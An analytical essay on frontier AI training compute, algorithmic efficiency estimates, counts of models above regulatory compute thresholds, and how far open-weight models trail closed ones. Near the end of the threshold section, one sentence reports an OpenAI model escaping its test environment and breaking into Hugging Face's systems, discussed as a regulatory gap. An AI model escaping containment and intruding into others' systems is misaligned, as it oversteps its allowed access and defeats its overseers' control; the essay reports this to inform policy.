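The best figures for *s* come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute, cost and capability of AI models. Its *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Its earlier *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6.

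Training costs have grown more slowly than training compute, by 3.5 times a year, because chips now deliver more computation per dollar. Epoch AI's researchers expected the largest computing cluster to cost about $200 billion by 2030 if the trend held. It may not hold, because longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch thinks that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them.

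The record price has also risen more slowly than 3.5 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* used Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and found that the most expensive known training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, in constant dollars. If the record had grown 3.5 times a year, that run would have cost more than sixty times as much as GPT-4's. A tenfold rise in three and a third years amounts to doubling each year, and with *s* at 2, an actor on a fixed budget falls behind by just under four months a year. However, developers now publish so little about their training that some more expensive runs may be missing from the data.

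### How fast algorithms and chips improve

The value of *a* is much less certain. To estimate it, researchers need models whose training compute they know, a measure of capability that works over several years, and a way to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger budgets. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this last problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

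σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version of *C*. It reduces a model to a single number, which hides some specialisation. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would predict.

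Using this scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, ranging from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

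Other estimates are both higher and lower. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, put the gain at 1.6 times a year if data and model size stay fixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year in a remark quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any model before them.

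These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure excludes better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI's figure includes models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, and it reflects any tuning to the benchmarks. For the access effect, the catch-up rate is arguably the right one, because a follower benefits from savings whatever their source. But Ho notes that learning from a stronger model makes existing capabilities cheaper without producing a model better than the best existing one. The leader's *a* is therefore probably lower than the follower's, so the efficiency terms do not cancel perfectly.

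Chips improve more slowly, and their progress is easier to measure. Epoch AI found that the average performance per dollar spent on chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). It hardly grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The gains were also unequal. In early 2025, a dollar that Google spent on its own TPU v6e chips bought nearly six times the peak performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100. A dollar spent on the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China, bought less than a third as much as one spent on the H100. Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would get less performance per dollar.

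The table shows the formulas' results for several estimates of *a*, with *h* at 1.49 and the leader's training compute growing fivefold a year. The last column assumes the follower's compute grows just as fast.

| Estimate | Gain per year (*a*) | Time for a $100 million capability to cost $1 million | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 5.3 years | 13 months |
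| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 60 | 1.0 years | 5 months |

The price of old capabilities is very sensitive to *a*, but the lag is much less sensitive to it. The 44-fold fall for image classifiers that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on was in the number of operations, not in cost as they presented it. Cost fell faster because chips also got cheaper. If we include cheaper chips, that curve brings the cost of reaching GPT-4's level down to $1 million in early 2028 rather than late 2031.

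Using a finished model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3.

### Gains that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that *a* is not the same for everyone, contrary to what we have assumed so far. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and most of these innovations each saved less than half the compute. Together with published estimates for innovations they did not test, the gains came to less than a hundredfold. An earlier paper, which Ho also led, had estimated the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

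They propose that some innovations save more computation as models get bigger. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer was about 6 times more efficient than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical large model of 2023, switching to the Transformer cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 350, and all the innovations together cut it by a factor of 3,360. They conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have.

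This rests on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the trend has to hold over more than five further orders of magnitude. "Small" here also means very small. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, used some 300 times more compute for that model than the 2023 figure in the extrapolation. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, hobbyists and university groups are at a disadvantage, but a company with thousands of chips probably isn't.

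It does weaken the argument that better algorithms will soon make any compute limit irrelevant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how researchers can mistake a single innovation that pays off more at each larger scale for a steady series of new ones. If compute stopped growing, much of this apparent progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues mention regulation as one thing that could stop compute from growing. But Ho points out that models improved greatly in the year before he wrote, without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale.

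Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 finished models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, to each model's training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, and with small developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

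The frontier percentages deserve some caution because the best early model in their data was Meta's Llama 2, although GPT-4 was already out and scores 12 points higher on the ECI. Starting from a smaller model exaggerates the growth of frontier compute, which they put at almost 5,000-fold. Growth that large would take more than five years at Epoch's rate of fivefold a year, but their data cover two and a half. The contrast between the frontier and lower levels is more convincing than the exact shares. Neil Thompson of MIT is also an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

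### Four models compared

Epoch AI has published a compute estimate and an ECI score for several well-known models. The ranges in the table are Epoch's confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | 126 (122–134) |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 0.19 | 142 (139–148) |
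| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 3.1 | 150 (146–158) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 0.28 | 148 (145–155) |

DeepSeek trained R1 with less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and R1 scored 16 points higher. If R1 had only matched GPT-4, the efficiency gain would be about 2.1 times a year. Since R1 did much better, the gain at GPT-4's level was presumably larger.

A smaller model gives a better idea of the size of the gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much compute as GPT-3, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Ho. That is about a seventieth of GPT-4's compute, and gpt-oss-20b has an ECI of 137. The implied gain is nearly sixfold a year, again as a minimum. With their chips at half speed, Falcon's developers would have used about the same amount of compute, at a cost of one or two million dollars. So by 2025 a small company could afford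 the final training run for a model that beats GPT-4, at least if it had OpenAI's data and experience.

Kimi K2.5, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. That would imply algorithmic progress of well over a hundredfold a year, which is not believable. Ho got an even less believable figure, 5^12 times a year, by comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. Comparing pairs of models is a poor way to measure the trend, because any error in a compute estimate, or any wasteful training run, directly distorts the result.

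The updated R1 and Kimi K2.5 easily passed GPT-4, but the best models had also improved, and the gap did not narrow. By Epoch AI's scores, the updated R1 was 5 points behind o3, the best model OpenAI had released, when it came out, and Kimi K2.5 was 7 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro at its own release. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 and reached 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

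The same figures don't fit well with the claim that the best models get more expensive. GPT-5 appeared 29 months after GPT-4 and was trained with about three times as much compute, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have meant nearly fifty times as much. Grok 4 was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times GPT-5's compute, and scored 147.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 broke a pattern in which each new GPT was about a hundred times larger than the last. Epoch's researchers thought OpenAI had chosen to put more work into the later stages of training on a smaller model, and expected GPT-6 to be larger again. It is therefore more accurate to say that costs are rising for the largest training runs, and for leading developers' total spending, than for whichever model is best.

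Most of that total spending is not counted in a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, including MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the Chinese followers. The table also omits failed training runs. Capacity for all this work has grown quickly. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) describes what one site could do in a month. A follower can skip some of the leader's failed experiments by copying what worked, but an outsider with $1 million could not expect to produce gpt-oss-20b on the first attempt.

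The count also omits the compute used to train any other model that supplied training data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Ho guesses that followers can reduce their compute several-fold this way, though probably not tenfold. To that extent, the followers' low compute figures depend on a leader having already trained the expensive model, so a rule that slowed the leaders would slow the followers too.

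Finally, the index measures what a model can do, not what it costs to use. Reasoning models such as R1 and GPT-5 work through a problem at length before they answer, so a higher cost per answer offsets part of the saving in training.

### Which premises the two trends support

The objection's first premise, that any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, is right. Even at Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, the cost falls 2.4-fold a year once cheaper chips are included, and the comparison between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b suggests a much faster decline. If anything, Narayanan and Kapoor were too cautious about the speed.

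The third premise, that too many actors will soon be able to build such models, follows only if "such models" means models of a fixed capability. If that capability is dangerous enough, cheaper training does let more developers afford to build a dangerous model, after a delay that depends on their budgets. But the model of training costs does not imply that more developers will reach the frontier as it advances. They would have to keep multiplying their spending along with the leaders, or find savings that the leaders cannot use.

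A compute threshold set at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 would have had to fall to about 8 × 10^23 by March 2026 if *a* is 3, and to 2 × 10^22 if *a* is 10, to keep covering every new model as capable as GPT-4. To keep covering only the largest runs, it would have had to rise to around 5 × 10^26. A regulator who wanted to do both would need two thresholds, and the lower one would now be close to the size of Falcon's training run or well below it, depending on *a*.

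## How many near-frontier models there are

By mid-2025, developers had trained about 33 publicly known models with at least 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's training compute. Only six of them were estimated to have used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. Some companies had overtaken GPT-4 with models trained on too little compute to appear in either count. The number of near-frontier models therefore depends on whether "near-frontier" means close in training compute, the measure the main laws so far use, or close in test results.

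### Models above 10^25 FLOP

The list of 33 comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers went through all the recent releases of seven companies that they knew had enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked more briefly at other known developers. To find models they might have missed, they searched public leaderboards for any that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which they estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They also checked two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Then they estimated the training compute of each candidate.

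Sorted by developer, the list looks like this:

| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 |
| Meta | United States | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
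| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

American companies made 26 of the models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. An authority could easily keep track of the twelve developers, although five are outside the United States.

Epoch's count of 33 models is uncertain. Its researchers rated only nine of their compute estimates as high-precision. They gave no estimate for eight models, but included them because the models performed well and their developers had plenty of hardware. For several others, they estimated compute from benchmark scores. They used models whose compute they knew to fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. They then found the compute that matched the new model's score on each curve and took the median across benchmarks.

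When Epoch's researchers tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, as it would have with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which the method put at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are on the list because the method put each at 1.6 × 10^25. Inflection-2.5 is on the list because the researchers assumed it used 10^25. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24, but the researchers raised the figure because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used 10^25.

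They also named 22 models that they believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. If all of those were above it, the total would be 55. But three of the 33 generate video, so they are less relevant to most worries about general-purpose AI, and Meta was still training one of the others, Llama 4 Behemoth.

### Models near the largest run

The largest run on the list is Grok-3's, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Six models have estimates of at least a tenth of that: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4 is well below that threshold. The six models come from five American developers, close to the six frontier labs that Metaculus forecasters expected at the end of 2025. The eight models without an estimate all belong to OpenAI or Google, so they could add to the number of models but not developers.

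This count changes whenever somebody trains a larger model, and outsiders don't know exactly how large the largest one is. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest run known to Epoch AI. But a LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also puts the leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If there has been a run of 1.3 × 10^27, the near-frontier threshold is now 1.3 × 10^26, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 remain from the 2025 list. A relative threshold can therefore exempt a company's model from regulation because a competitor trained a much larger one, even though the exempted model is as capable as before.

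A relative definition can also fix the answer in advance. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database behind most of these counts, classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten with the most training compute at release. That definition is convenient for following trends, but not useful for measuring whether the frontier is getting more crowded.

### How two teams projected the numbers

In spring 2025 two teams used Epoch's data to forecast how many models would pass various thresholds. Both counted only models that become public and are notable, for instance because they set a benchmark record or have many users.

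Epoch AI first estimated the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying spending on the computing cluster by the performance a dollar buys and the length of the run. With mid-range figures, a $3 billion cluster of Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of top speed would do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok-3. Epoch then assumed that each year's other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many came within a tenth of it. To count the models above each threshold, it extrapolated the total number of notable models, which had grown by 18% a year, and drew that many at random from the distribution.

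The median result was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. In a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only three models a year come near the frontier, the total for 2030 is 61. In an aggressive one, with a $1 trillion cluster and more than 50 such models a year, it is 528. When the team tested the method on older data, its predictions of the number of new models in a year were off by an average of 5 two years ahead and 8.5 five years ahead. Errors of that size are large if only a few models pass a threshold, though small if hundreds do.

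Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The largest run would take between 5% and 50% of this training compute.

Kumar and Manning divided up the compute using a pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023. Models no bigger than a fraction *x* of the year's largest had together used about *x*^*k* of all training compute, with *k* between 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest get 10% of the compute, and bigger ones get the other 90%. Kumar and Manning then added randomly drawn models to each size range until its compute was used up.

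The median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 with more than 10^26 (45 to 148). In the forecast, the number of new models above each fixed threshold rises every year, but the median number trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals for those years together range from 6 to 35.

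A short calculation shows why the relative count hardly moves. Suppose model sizes lie evenly on a logarithmic scale between a tenth of the largest run and the largest run itself. The average model in that range then takes 0.39 times as much compute as the largest, and the number of models is about

*N* = 0.9 / (0.39λ)

When λ is 16%, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, *N* is just over 14. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so it can grow a hundredfold without changing *N*. But *N* does depend on how concentrated compute is. It is about 5 if the largest run uses half of all training compute, and about 46 if that run uses a twentieth. The stable forecast therefore follows mostly from assuming that λ stays constant. That assumption may be reasonable, but the forecast is not independent evidence that the number of near-frontier models will stay small.

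Past counts support this only loosely. Kumar and Manning counted 7 models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch's team gave a historical median of three a year, presumably because they went back to 2010, when few organisations trained large models. In Epoch's median scenario, the number grows by 11% a year to 11 in 2030, which implies six or seven in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's figure.

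| Threshold | Known models | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, running total | 24 at end of 2024; 33 by mid-2025 | – | 45 at end of 2025; 77 at end of 2026; 165 at end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP, running total | 3 by late 2025 | 10 by 2026; 30 by start of 2027; 235 by 2030 | 7 at end of 2025; 24 at end of 2026; 81 at end of 2028 |
| A tenth of the largest run, new models per year | 4 to 9 in first half of 2025 | 11 in 2030 | 14 in 2025; 15 in 2026 |

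### How the projections compare with the count so far

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP was roughly on track when Epoch's list ended. The list grew from 24 such models at the end of 2024 to 33 by the middle of 2025. At that pace it would have reached 42 by the end of the year, just under their median forecast.

Four models released in the first half of 2025 have estimated compute above a tenth of Grok-3's, and up to five more from OpenAI and Google may also exceed that level. This relative count is nearer to Kumar and Manning's projection of 14 for the whole year than to the six or seven implied by Epoch's median scenario, though half a year is too short to conclude much.

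Fewer known models exceed 10^26 FLOP than either team expected. Epoch's list has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 became a third later in 2025. Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for that year. Claude Opus 4 may not exceed 10^26, since Epoch's researchers thought its compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Other models may well exceed it, because the leading companies keep these figures secret.

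Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The models below 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier of capability. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that the figure includes the later stages of training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to be above 10^26.

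For Kumar and Manning's median to be right, developers had to release 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026. If Anthropic released only a few, the other companies working at that scale would have to release the rest. But OpenAI also seems to be training smaller models than expected, since GPT-5 is estimated at 6.6 × 10^25. The true count is therefore probably below both medians, though it could still be within Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38.

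Both teams extrapolated compute growth and left out the possibility that better algorithms would let leading developers advance without larger training runs. Epoch's team listed this among the limitations of their model. They also expected more notable models every year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 for 2025, down from 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. Those numbers also come from Epoch's database. Some models enter it late because they need time to collect citations, so the decline may shrink or disappear.

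### Counting by capability

DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the twelve developers on the 10^25 list, but both have passed GPT-4 on the ECI with far less training compute. Stanford HAI gives a more extreme example, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These results don't show that the institute matches xAI in general ability, but they are evidence that more than twelve developers matter.

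OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all clearly passed the original GPT-4, and the Allen Institute probably has on some tests. The full number must be higher. For 2025, Stanford HAI's chart of notable models lists 20 organisations, including Alibaba with 11 models and LG's research lab and Tsinghua University with 4 each. Some of these models may be too specialised to compete with GPT-4 in general use, and the chart may omit some capable developers. Between a dozen and a few dozen developers seems a fair guess.

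China also looks much more important on this measure. It accounts for 30 of the notable models of 2025, compared with 50 for the United States, but only 4 of the 33 models on the compute list.

The number of developers who *could* match GPT-4 is larger still. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b beat it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found only 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. By May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324, though some of the increase probably comes from more thorough searching. If their developers averaged about 2.75 models each, like those on the 10^25 list, there would be nearly 120 developers.

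Most of those developers lack OpenAI's data and methods, and many of their models are much weaker than GPT-4. But they have already done training runs within roughly a factor of three of the compute required. This count gives the most support to the objection's third premise, that there will soon be too many capable actors to police, because an authority could register 120 developers but could not inspect each of them as closely as it could inspect five.

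In August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The requests concerned systemic risk, the European term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, and checking the answers is much harder than sending the requests, but more than 30 recipients is still a manageable number.

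### What each threshold covers and misses

The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York use 10^26 (Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, compares them). A fixed number is easy to write into law and lets a developer know in advance whether a planned model will qualify, but the workload grows as more models exceed it. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, or almost one a week.

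That would require more staff, but it isn't the uncontrollable spread that people who raise the objection predict. A regulator would also have to watch fewer than the total of 165 models for 2028, because that total includes every model since GPT-4, even those nobody uses any more. If developers continued to average 2.75 models each, the 165 models would come from 60 developers. There would probably be fewer developers than that, since the same few companies keep releasing new models, which raises the average.

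Sacks objects to the number of companies that a fixed threshold would eventually cover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his criticism of a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He estimated that the leading models use about a hundred times as much compute as the threshold. He is right that a fixed threshold will cover more startups as compute gets cheaper, but "most of Silicon Valley" goes well beyond either projection, and most startups don't train large models.

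McCandlish has the opposite worry, that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not only the size of a single training run.

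Even a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. A regulator who lowered the threshold enough to include such models would also cover many weaker ones trained with the same compute but less skill.

A relative threshold keeps the list short, but it now risks leaving out some of the best models. If the largest run is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, most 2026 Claude models fall below it, including some that were at the frontier of capability when they were released. This threshold made more sense when the developers who used the most compute also had the most capable models. It would still identify the companies that can afford the largest runs, which may be useful if the next dangerous capability comes from scale.

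Regulators can use compute as a first filter and add models by other means. Under the AI Act, the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has reported it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. To use this power well, officials would have to search leaderboards for models that perform better than their compute would suggest, roughly as Epoch's researchers did.

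Any count also needs a rule for derived versions. Epoch's projection treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But the list of 33 includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, and OpenAI probably built them on an existing model at least as capable as GPT-4o. European guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, that is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Kimi K2.5's entire training took. A company could therefore put a great deal of work into an existing model without legally creating a new one. California's SB 53 instead adds the compute used for retraining to the total. Kumar and Manning warned that their forecasts might be too low if regulators also covered companies that modify somebody else's model.

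Nobody outside the companies can count the models they have not released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. 虎嗅网's article argues that it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied, because OpenAI had not released the model. McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the same gap, since rules that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP did not cover the incident.

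## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

In 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models that were two to eight months older. The range is wide because the gap depends on the test, even for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, was about two months behind on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on the US government's tests.

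If the capability lag were several years, regulators and defenders could act on what they learned from a closed model before anyone could download an equally capable one. Controls on closed models would hardly matter if the lag were a few weeks.

### How to measure a lag

To measure how far open models trail closed ones, researchers score both on one scale and find when a closed model first matched the best open model's score. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. It estimates how much harder one benchmark is than another from the scores of models tested on both.

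ECI scores are on an arbitrary scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A difference of a few points can mean a large difference on a hard test. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini scores three points higher than GPT-5 nano. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 mini solves 19% and GPT-5 nano solves 8%.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, is a typical case. GPT-5 had fallen just short of that score in August 2025, and the first closed model to pass it appears to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the closed models, and at least six points behind the best of them, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7 in March.

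An open model's lag behind the best closed models is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, so the average lag over time is longer than the lag at release. Epoch AI calculates this average by finding the best open model on each day and measuring how long ago a closed model first surpassed it.

Epoch's researchers also allow for error in the scores, which shortens their estimate of the lag. Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so it may not be worse than Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recalculate the whole index many times, each time with a random sample of the benchmark results. They count an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous threshold.

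### From a year to a few months

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were roughly a year behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek-V2 fits that estimate, as it came within the margin of error of GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. In October 2025 Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the lag and found an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in ECI scores was 7 points.

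At least part of the drop in the estimated lag must come from the change of method rather than from open models catching up quickly. The 2025 average covers everything since January 2023, including most of the period in which the earlier analysis had found a lag of about a year.

The gap has also varied widely around the average. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Sernau had predicted in the Google memo that open models would eclipse OpenAI's, and for about seven weeks the best open model was at least level with the best closed one.

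For January to May 2026, Epoch's researchers found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). They describe this as slightly wider than before. But four months is well within the earlier interval, and the researchers had changed the calculation again, so this is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

Four months may also be too low. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, the 8-point gap is nearly seven months of progress. When Epoch's researchers dropped the 5% rule and required the open model to have the higher score, the estimated lag rose to six months, much closer to that figure.

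*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a different history with a different index, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It measures each lag on the open model's release date. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model by mid-June 2026 and trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

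On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was only three and a half months behind, because closed models had first passed its score that September. The two indexes' estimates of its lag therefore differ by six months. Artificial Analysis's current index is probably less reliable for ranking older models, because it consists of tests that are hard for today's models.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and on some tests it nearly closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for web page and app design. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 came out in June, so the lag on this index may have been little more than a month, unless an earlier closed model had already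 reached 57.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), thought Kimi K3's benchmark scores overstated its practical performance. He also pointed out that its preliminary, unofficial ECI was exactly where the existing trend for Chinese models predicted. If that is right, Kimi K3 neither narrowed nor widened the gap with the frontier.

### Government tests of cybersecurity and general ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared open and closed models in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the other 44 are in between. Each model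 had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

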